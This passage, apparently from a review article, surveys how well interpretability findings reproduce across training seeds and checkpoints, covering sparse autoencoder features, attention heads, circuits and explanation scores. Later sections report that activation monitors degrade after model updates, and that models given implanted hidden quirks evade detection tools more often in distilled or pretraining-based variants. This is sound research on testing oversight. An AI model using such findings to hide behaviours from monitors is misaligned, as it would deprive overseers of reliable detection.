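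The order of the features is arbitrary, because shuffling the columns of W_dec and the rows of W_enc in the same way leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Researchers therefore match features by direction. Some take the nearest feature in the other dictionary, measured by cosine similarity, while others use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The usual threshold for a match is a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45°. Two random directions are almost never this close in a space with many dimensions. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14.

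### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30 per cent of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 per cent for one with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35 per cent of the features in any one of the nine still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

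Many of the unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given only this description, a language model could distinguish, with 86.5 per cent accuracy, texts that activated the feature from texts that didn't. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to something else. A single training run therefore misses features that people would want to know about. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a full list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

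In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual features reappear when only an SAE's initial weights change. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average was about 75 per cent, but few features were close to it. About half were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and roughly a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

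The figures of 30 and 75 per cent conflict less than they seem to. Gerasimov's group used a much smaller dictionary and a different part of a different model, and compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that in some of its SAEs, about 50 per cent of the active features had a match by decoder direction, but only about 35 per cent passed the stricter test that Paulo and Belrose used.

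Reconstruction can be good even when few features are reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the full SAE, but only 2 per cent of features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. But when Gerasimov's group extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

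### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by setting N stable features to zero and, in a separate run, 4N unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because these are active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. With four times as many features, the unstable group was active about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable group. Even so, removing it barely changed the reconstruction, while removing the stable group did much more damage. The effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions followed the same pattern.

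Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Among descriptions of unstable features, 39 per cent mention a "substring", such as "Tro" at the start of a word, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often mention a "phrase" (32 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for unstable features). One stable feature, for example, responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

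On this evidence, ignoring unstable features loses little on average. But an average over ordinary text is a poor measure of a rarely active feature, which could matter a great deal in the few places where it is active. Someone searching a model for a rare and dangerous behaviour can't assume that the relevant feature is among the stable ones.

### Different features, same subspace

A feature can fail to reappear even though the new SAE represents the same information, because the new SAE may have divided it up differently. The smallest clear example has four dimensions. One dictionary is the standard basis, (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The other is the normalised Hadamard basis:

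½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

All eight vectors have length 1, so the cosine between a standard vector and a Hadamard vector is one entry of the Hadamard vector, either +0.5 or −0.5. No feature matches at the 0.7 threshold, so the measured overlap between the dictionaries is zero. Yet both dictionaries span the same four-dimensional space, and each can reconstruct any activation in it exactly. In a network with 768 dimensions, two SAEs that learned the same four-dimensional subspace would agree about something substantial, even though feature matching would show no overlap.

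Sparsity can make one basis better than the other, but only if the data are sparser in that basis. The activation (2, 0, 0, 0) needs one standard feature, or all four Hadamard features with a weight of 1 each. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) needs all four standard features, but only one Hadamard feature. If the data contain mostly activations of the first type, training an SAE for sparsity favours the standard basis. If both types are equally common, the two dictionaries are equally sparse, and which one the SAE learns can depend on the seed.

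Gerasimov's group found signs of this in GPT-2. The directions of unstable features had a lower effective rank, meaning that they were spread over fewer dimensions (59 to 65 per cent of those available, compared with about 80 per cent for stable features). The main directions of one seed's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other seeds, but two such subspaces would overlap considerably by chance, since 60 per cent of 768 dimensions is still about 460. A second test is more convincing. The group trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE, and it worked about as well on SAEs with other seeds. The unstable features evidently lie in a recognisable region of the space, even though their individual directions differ between seeds.

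Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered a similar subspace for them. This shows that crowding many features into few dimensions is enough to cause the instability, but they point out that it doesn't show every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

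The subspace is thus reproducible even though the individual features are not, just as the decay constant β for alkanes is reproducible even though individual contacts are not. The spare directions resemble those that let equally accurate probes differ. But the subspace is less useful than β, because people train SAEs to get features they can name, and they have no name for a subspace of several hundred dimensions.

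Mathematics does give conditions under which the features themselves are unique. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, apply an existing theorem about dictionaries of m features of which at most k are active at once. Suppose that different combinations of k features never produce the same activation, and that two dictionaries both reconstruct the data exactly. Then they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features, provided the data include a suitable set of

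k · C(m, k)²

examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. For 16 features with 3 active, that is 940,800 examples. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since in a simulation of this size Song and colleagues needed only 50,000 examples to recover features with an average cosine of 0.97 to the true ones. For the SAEs of Gerasimov's group, with 16,384 features and 64 active, the formula gives more than 10³⁶⁰. Those SAEs also left about 11 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, so the requirement of exact reconstruction fails too.

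### Why a small dictionary agrees better

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of just 15 features, compared with Llama's 131,000, to get a short list of the kinds of step a model takes when it reasons. They averaged the activations over each sentence of the model's reasoning and trained a TopK SAE on these averages with five different seeds. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3 per cent) matched between two runs, and the mean cosine was 0.886.

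An SAE with only 15 features to describe activations in thousands of dimensions has to use them on the largest differences between sentences. Leaving one of these out would make the reconstruction clearly worse, so the seed has little influence. A large dictionary has room for thousands of rarer patterns, and many different choices among them reduce the error by nearly the same amount. Song's group found a similar difference between common and rare features within a single dictionary. In SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched features had an average cosine of 0.51 if they were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 if they were active more than 26,700 times.

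A small dictionary can still be unstable. Song's group trained SAEs on simulated data and found that runs agreed best when the dictionary size matched the number of true features. With 80 true features and a dictionary of 160, the SAE recovered the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other only to 0.77 because the spare features could differ between runs. With 800 true features and a dictionary of 80, agreement fell to 0.60. Nobody knows the right dictionary size for a language model. Venhoff's averaging over sentences may also have removed much of the detail that seeds would have disagreed on.

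The effect of dictionary size in real models is also mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell steadily as they enlarged the dictionary. When Gerasimov's group enlarged theirs from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features rose from 6 to 47 per cent in one layer of Pythia-160M but fell from 22 to 9 per cent in one layer of GPT-2.

Percentages can also make large dictionaries look worse than they are. Thirty per cent of Llama's 131,000 features is about 39,000, while 42 per cent of Pythia's 32,768 is about 14,000. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the number of shared features can grow while their share shrinks. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts such growth. It proposes that activations are built from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries keep the most common ones and add rarer ones. Peng,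 Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072. This is good evidence for a common core, but that core is about 2,900 features, or 2 per cent of the largest dictionary, and the test compared SAEs of different sizes, not different seeds.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

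A clear description that predicts when a feature is active may not be enough to show that the feature is real if it doesn't reappear across training seeds. Researchers produce such descriptions automatically by having one language model read texts that activate the feature and describe what they have in common. A second model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new texts, and the accuracy of its predictions is called the explanation score.

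In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose trained weights they had replaced with random ones. The explanation scores were similar to those for the original trained models, especially at larger sizes. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector.

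As with the probes on a randomised BERT, the likely reason is that the text already has structure and a random network preserves much of it. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to explain, and random networks have many such features. When Heap's group counted how many distinct tokens each feature responded to, they found that the variety grew in later layers of trained networks, while most features in random networks still responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score can't show that SAEs find more in trained models.

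When Gerasimov's group repeated its analysis on a random GPT-2, it found almost no stable features, although explanations could still score highly. Stability across seeds is therefore worth reporting alongside explanation scores, because it can distinguish a trained model from a random one when those scores may not.

### The scores are unstable too

Explanation scores depend heavily on how researchers compute them. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, kept the features fixed and varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the explanations and the wording of the explanations. They also compared three types of SAE. For each of four ways of scoring, they measured reliability as

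σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where σ²_between is the variance between features and σ²_within is the variance in one feature's score when the procedure changes. A value of 1 means that only the feature matters, and a value near 0 means that the score says almost nothing lasting about the feature. These are the results for Pythia-160M.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
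|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

In simulation, the second model predicts how strongly each word activates the feature. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the feature, and in fuzzing it judges whether someone has marked the right words. Purity measures whether the strongest activations all involve the described concept. Rewording an explanation mostly did little harm, but drawing new examples from the same texts made simulation and purity scores useless for comparing features.

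Together, the four choices in the procedure accounted for more of the variance than the type of SAE did, for every score and both models tested. This comparison is uneven because it sets four sources of variance against one, but single choices often accounted for more than the type of SAE too. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent. Better scores reported for a new type of SAE may therefore reflect a difference in procedure.

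Some of the variation between collections of texts may be legitimate, since a feature for programming code should look different on Wikipedia. That can't explain variation between draws from the same collection, and it can't easily explain why the ten best-explained features differed between two collections of general web text slightly more than random choices would. The mean detection score was much steadier, staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections, so van der Ben and colleagues warn that a stable average can hide changes in individual features' scores. A weakness of their measure is that it also comes out low when the features are all about equally easy to explain.

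### Making features more reproducible

One remedy is to choose a different type of SAE. In Gerasimov's comparison on GPT-2, the standard design had hardly any unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, was in between.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
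|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Paulo and Belrose also found the standard design more stable than TopK. Song's group found the opposite, with an average matched cosine of 0.80 for TopK on Pythia-160M. They chose each SAE's settings to maximise agreement between runs, and their standard SAEs had many rarely active features that lowered the average. The ranking may therefore depend on the settings and on how a study counts rarely active features.

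Jedryszek and Crook instead added a penalty on the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of active features that passed the strict matching test across three seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. It also left most of the dictionary's features inactive, and in one set-up only 1,699 of 16,384 stayed active. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller SAE would do much the same, but they didn't test this.

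They also report that adding a feature's direction to the model's activations changed its output in the expected way in 13.0 per cent of trials with the penalty, compared with 6.3 per cent without it. But they could test only features with a valid explanation. All 300 features sampled without the penalty had one, compared with 185 of the 300 sampled with it. If the other 115 counted as failures, the rate with the penalty would be 8.0 per cent.

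Gerasimov's group pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They then built a new full-size SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible features and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and its average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. However, its score fell from 0.107 to 0.090 on a test of whether switching off the features for one category leaves other categories unaffected.

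The main drawback is the extra computation, since even a small pool of four requires training four SAEs to get one. The final round of training also made some features less reproducible again, which suggests that good reconstruction partly relies on directions that vary with the seed. Because pooling selects for features that appear in many runs, it can also discard meaningful ones that appear in only a few, such as the feature for Supreme Court citations.

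## The same model trained again, and other checkpoints

If two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from one model learn different features, the model can't be the reason. Retraining the model produces a network with different weights, so if a researcher finds a different circuit in it, either the method is unreliable or the two networks work differently.

### Strong and weak universality

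The universality hypothesis is the claim that similar models learn similar features and circuits. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), if the hypothesis held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features and look for the same entries in every model. If it is mostly false, they have to study each important model from scratch.

The strong and weak claims from the first section are two versions of this hypothesis. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, and weak universality as the claim that models share only underlying principles, while their features and circuits are partly arbitrary.

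A small network that learns to add on a clock face with n hours shows the difference. To add a and b, such a network gives each possible answer c a score close to

Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, so the right answer scores highest. With n = 113 and only one frequency, the runner-up still gets 0.9985. Each frequency has different runners-up, so using several widens the lead. But the task doesn't favour any particular frequency. There are 56 distinct ones for n = 113, and a network that uses five of them can choose them in about 3.8 million ways.

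Chughtai and colleagues extended this algorithm to other operations of the same mathematical type (finite groups) and checked it by examining the internals of trained networks. In one network that learned to combine reorderings of five objects, two of the algorithm's six possible components accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output scores. Networks with other seeds used the same algorithm but differed in which components they learned, how many, and in what order. This is good evidence for weak universality and against the strong form, at least for these tasks.

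Defenders of universality reply that some reported differences disappear when the networks are described better. An earlier study concluded that two network designs learn different circuits for clock addition. The "clock" circuit adds two angles, so every pair (a, b) lands on a circle at distance 1 from the centre. The "pizza" circuit adds two points on the circle as vectors, so a pair lands at distance 2|cos(πk(a − b)/n)|, which is large when the points are close together and zero when they are opposite. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) studied all the neurons that shared a frequency as one group, and included trained networks that the earlier study had published. In both designs, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of a group's variation, the pairs filled a disc, and the neurons were most active when the two points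 were close, which means that both had learned the pizza circuit.

A third design, which receives the two inputs side by side instead of added together, formed a four-dimensional doughnut shape. Moisescu-Pareja's group places this shape in the same family because flattening the doughnut gives the disc. That is mathematically correct, but the broader the family, the less it helps a researcher predict what the next network will contain.

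For larger networks, the evidence depends on whether researchers compare neurons or representations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons recur across GPT-2 models with different seeds. It adds that neurons often respond to several concepts, which may hide features that do recur. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects studies that found similar representations across seeds, widths and architectures, and even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text.

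*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that networks trained from two seeds learn the same features up to a rotation, which could reconcile such results. A rotation changes the feature directions but keeps the angles between them, so the same concepts could be related in both networks even if none of their feature directions match. The proposal fits the paper's data from a two-layer model and Pythia-70M. But a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, so a good match is convincing only for features that weren't used to find the rotation.

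### Attention heads in retrained models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested attention heads on an unusually large scale, training 1,210 models across 26 architectures. Twenty-four of the architectures were small, with two, four or eight layers, and each was trained with 50 seeds. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, each trained with five seeds.

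For each prompt, an attention head produces a table of how much each token draws on itself and on every earlier token. Two networks' tables are directly comparable, because the rows and columns stand for the same tokens. Bali's group compared a head i in one network with every head j in the same layer of a retrained network, averaged the cosine similarity of their tables over 100 prompts, and kept the best match. The head's stability is the average of these best matches over the other N − 1 networks:

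S_i = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_n max_j s(i, j, n)

Here s(i, j, n) is the average similarity between head i and head j of network n. Taking the maximum is necessary because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again in the last layers. Across architectures, deeper models had a larger dip in the middle layers. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches still came from a similar depth.

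A score of 0.70 shows less similarity than it seems to, because attention weights are never negative and so even unrelated heads score well above zero. Suppose that one head always attends to the previous token and another spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. For a prompt of T tokens, their cosine similarity is √(H/T), where H = 1 + ½ + … + 1/T. This is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from five to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall is probably arithmetic, because different heads get higher similarity scores on short prompts. The lower scores on longer prompts are therefore the better measure of stability.

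Redundancy may also partly explain the high scores in the outer layers. Within a single network, heads in the early and late layers resemble one another, while heads in the middle layers are more distinct. A good match is easy to find when a layer has several similar heads, but a distinctive head in the middle has one only if the retrained network learned the same pattern.

Bali's group also looked for a cause of the instability and found that layers with larger query weights, which help determine which tokens a head draws information from, tended to be less stable. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to −0.96 in the 18 architectures with more than two layers. The group therefore trained a second set of models with AdamW, a version of the usual Adam training method that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. This clearly raised stability in the eight- and twelve-layer models and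 in all models with attention heads but no MLP blocks, and it barely changed prediction quality. AdamW makes the copies themselves more alike, as more regular edges do for graphene contacts, but doesn't improve how they are measured. Developers of large language models commonly use AdamW already, so the figure of 0.70, which comes from a model trained with Adam, may overstate the problem in their models.

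The heads write their results into the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds to and passes on. To compare residual streams, the group recorded how similar each pair of prompts looked inside one network and checked whether the same pairs looked similar in another. This measure, centred kernel alignment, ignores rotations. The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads, which would explain how networks with different heads produce similar outputs. It also fits the finding that autoencoders recover similar subspaces from different features. But the scores for the residual stream and the heads are on different scales, so the size of the gap means little, and Bali and colleagues warn that such measures can mislead.

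They also switched off heads one at a time and found that unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions in later layers than in earlier ones. If that is right, some of the components most worth explaining are the hardest to find again. This is the least secure of their results because the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

### What would count as the same circuit

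In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M track noun phrases, and asks what anyone should expect after retraining. Head numbers are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same ones. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways in which circuits in two models could correspond. The table applies them to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

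| Correspondence | What the circuits have in common | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job | Found in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training | Similar course of development |
| Positional | They are in the same layer or at the same relative depth | Similar relative depth |
| Relational | They connect to similar components | Work with a previous-token head |
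| Configurational | They occupy a similar region of the space of weights | Not studied, as far as Trott knows |

Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary. The other kinds are further evidence that two circuits are the same, and circuits can correspond in one way but not another.

Trott tested two of the five on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints. For each head, Trott measured the average share of attention that went to the previous token in sentences from ten stories.

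In all four sizes, such heads appeared after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. These correlations somewhat overstate the similarity, because any two curves that start near zero and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. But the timing was also consistent, although the curves for larger models started rising slightly earlier and rose more steeply.

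The heads' position was less consistent. In Pythia-14M they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and there was little agreement between model sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined nine seeds of the same model for heads that help settle the meaning of ambiguous words. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the layers of the most important heads varied there too.

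Trott's measurements show where heads attend, but not what they contribute to the output. The result therefore supports the claim that heads develop similarly across seeds, but it doesn't establish that they have the same function.

### Checkpoints of one training run

A circuit can also change within a single training run while the behaviour it supports stays much the same. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. The median accuracy of the ten smaller models was already 96.9 per cent by step 2,000 and was 91.7 per cent at the end of training.

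At each checkpoint, the group used two tests to look for the smallest set of neurons at the subject of the sentence that carried at least half of the effect. In the first, replacing the neurons' values with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. In the second, replacing them with the values from the same sentence with a plural subject had to move the preference at least halfway to its level for the plural sentence.

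In Pythia-1B, this took 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Most of the neurons persisted, and 18 of the 21 were still in the set at the end of training. But the attention heads that carried information about number from the subject to the verb changed. Two heads did this early in training, and a different head did it later. A researcher who published the circuit from step 2,000 would have named the wrong heads for the finished model, and could not have detected the error from the model's accuracy.

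Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found a similar turnover of induction heads in three models with about 1 billion active parameters, each examined at ten checkpoints. Two-thirds of the final induction heads were recognisable within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training, yet the early and final circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.29 to 0.33. Both findings can be true if the early circuit also contained heads that later dropped out. For example, if an early circuit of ten heads and a final one of six share four, the early circuit contains two-thirds of the final heads, but the Jaccard index is 4/12, or 0.33.

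Some of this turnover reflects Xu's use of attention patterns to identify the heads. Xu disabled heads that no longer met the definition and found that those that had started attending mainly to the first token were unimportant for the task. Others had become detectors of repeated tokens, and these still mattered because spotting the repetition is one step of induction.

A model's algorithm may be more stable than the components that carry it out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) worked out how the finished Pythia-160M identifies indirect objects, then measured whether earlier checkpoints did it the same way. Attention heads joined and left the circuit, but the algorithm did not shift dramatically, and larger Pythia models also scored highly on the same measures. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a claim about what one numbered neuron detects is at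 the wrong level of description, and that a scientific theory should describe what stays the same. That is good advice for a theory of language models, but it helps less with monitoring or editing a particular model, which requires knowing the components that model uses now.

Developers also keep changing models after the main training run, which can make existing probes less accurate. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes on a 3-billion-parameter model, then tested them unchanged after the model received a little extra training in refusing requests. Their AUROC fell by roughly 8 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Storing the weights at lower precision, without further training, harmed the probes much less.

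The information that probes detect usually survives such updates. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), new probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the old probes had been using an outdated direction. Repeating the safety training independently gave similar losses, so one unlucky run was not the cause. The losses also depended on the type of update. Safety training left refusal probes comparatively stable, while privacy training did the most damage to probes for private information.

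Longer training can move the activations further. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and that correcting for a rotation recovered only about half of the change. This gives some reason to doubt that networks differ only by a rotation, although it concerns checkpoints of one model, not separate seeds. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, by contrast, a probe trained at step 400,000 of an 8-billion-parameter model still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. That probe predicted whether the model would succeed at a task, and the studies also differ in model and probe design. Together with the successful transfers described earlier, these results suggest that nobody can assume a probe still works after an update without testing it again.

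### Models trained to have a known quirk

To test interpretability methods, researchers need models whose inner workings they already partly know. One option is a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have an odd behaviour that the method must then uncover. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the outcome of such a test depends on how the model acquired the behaviour.

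They made 61 model organisms from two base models of about 1 billion parameters. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. Six of the seven training methods added the quirk to a finished model by training on example conversations, on documents that mentioned it, or on pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh worked the quirk into the preference data from the base model's original training. With few exceptions, models with the same quirk displayed it at rates within 6 percentage points of the seventh method's.

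Even so, how easily the methods found a quirk varied widely, and the ranking of training recipes changed with the quirk, the base model and the interpretability method. Quirks from the original training data were usually among the hardest to find. Earlier work had reported that diluting the quirk data with unrelated text reliably made a quirk harder to detect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), dilution clearly lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

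The group also trained 96 "students" on the answers of other models that had the quirks. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1 per cent of cases for the trained models, but in only 16.3 per cent for their students. A developer who tested activation oracles only on the usual kind of model organism could therefore greatly overestimate how well they work.

Changing the order of the training data had little effect by comparison. The group trained each variant of the cake quirk with three data orders, and the scores mostly stayed close together. Reordering the data is a milder change than retraining from scratch, because none of the runs started from random weights. The cake quirk was also generally hard to detect, which left less room for the scores to vary.

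*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) attributes the differences between recipes partly to the damage that some of them do to the model. Two of the cake models showed the quirk at the same rate of about 71 per cent, but one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 of Szablewski's models, success with the logit lens, which translates activations directly into likely words, correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general-knowledge test. Those models had only three quirks between them, which is too few to show that the damage made the quirk harder to read. But when Wang's group retrained 80 models from another collection by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

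This explanation is incomplete, because working the quirk into the original training data should do little damage, yet it often produced quirks that were hard to find with activation oracles. Different tools may respond to different side effects of training. So models that show a behaviour equally often may still not be equally good tests.

### Small models and missing copies

All the comparisons of language models across seeds described here used small models. The largest model that Bali's group retrained had 124 million parameters, and they used only five seeds for it. Trott's largest had 410 million, and Yao's group had only one seed of Pythia-1B. Retrained copies of frontier models aren't available, and Trott notes that most developers release neither extra seeds nor intermediate checkpoints.

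The small models don't show whether larger ones would be more or less consistent, either. In Bali's experiments, the dip in the middle layers got worse as models became deeper, which suggests that large models might be less consistent. Trott found that the timing of previous-token heads agreed better between larger models of different sizes, which suggests the opposite. The two studies measured different kinds of correspondence, so both trends could continue.

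## Testing the comparison point by point

Two fields can be alike in many ways without giving us reason to apply a lesson from one to the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two tests that exclude such cases. First, in the field that supplies the lesson, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the feature that the argument transfers. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the other field, so the fields must have no critical difference.

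Whether a difference is critical depends on the conclusion. Among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that among boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The extra dimension matters only if the proof for rectangles relies on having two dimensions. Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, points out that this standard is easy to meet, since one shared critical feature is enough if no critical feature is known to differ.

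The comparison between molecular junctions and interpretability has four premises:

1. A reading depends jointly on the object and on how the instrument is coupled to it.
2. Small, unrecorded differences in the coupling change the reading.
3. Controlling the coupling better, or averaging over it, makes readings agree.
4. Some quantities derived from the readings agree even when the readings don't.

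If all four hold in both fields, the chemists' remedies are worth trying on interpretability findings.

### Objects, couplings and small differences

A junction's conductance depends on the contacts as well as the molecule, and there is none if either end of the molecule is uncoupled. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues describe a circuit as a joint product of the model and the procedure that estimates it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue more generally that what researchers can discover about a model depends on how they can interact with it. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

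The premise therefore holds in both fields, but interpretability researchers, unlike chemists, can write down their coupling exactly, whether it is a baseline or a pair of prompts.

The same contrast affects the premise about unrecorded differences. Besides the binding site, *Advances and challenges in single-molecule electron transport* lists hydrogen left on the anchor group, other molecules on the metal surface and ions that rearrange themselves when the voltage changes. Experiments seldom reveal these details. In interpretability, changing the pair of prompt wordings turned Noël's probe direction by about 68°. A paper could easily leave the wording out, but it is in the code, so the researchers can publish it. That would let other groups explain why their results differ, but the results would still disagree because different wordings give different directions even when both are documented.

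### Control and averaging

Some of the best evidence that controlling the contact helps comes from an experiment in which the contact was visible. *Advances and challenges* describes a three-legged molecule that stands on a gold surface with a short wire pointing upwards. At low temperature, the experimenters located the molecule with a scanning tunnelling microscope and lowered the tip onto the wire. Once a bond had formed, the conductance was 3.5 × 10⁻³ G0, and it varied by less than a factor of 1.4 between different tips and molecules. Nobody has made the same comparison with benzenedithiol, so the choice of molecule may explain some of this agreement, but we would expect such agreement if contacts cause the spread.

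Averaging reduces only the variation that the average includes. Suppose that m set-ups each produce n readings, that the set-ups' typical values have a standard deviation of σ_b, and that readings within one set-up have a standard deviation of σ_w. If all of these vary independently, the variance of the overall mean is

σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mn)

Suppose σ_b is half a power of ten and σ_w is a full power of ten. A single set-up with 3,000 junctions then leaves an uncertainty of a factor of 3.2, nearly all of it from variation between set-ups. Five set-ups with 600 junctions each give the same number of readings but reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.7. For the same reason, Noël's scores improved with more wordings but hardly at all with more task texts.

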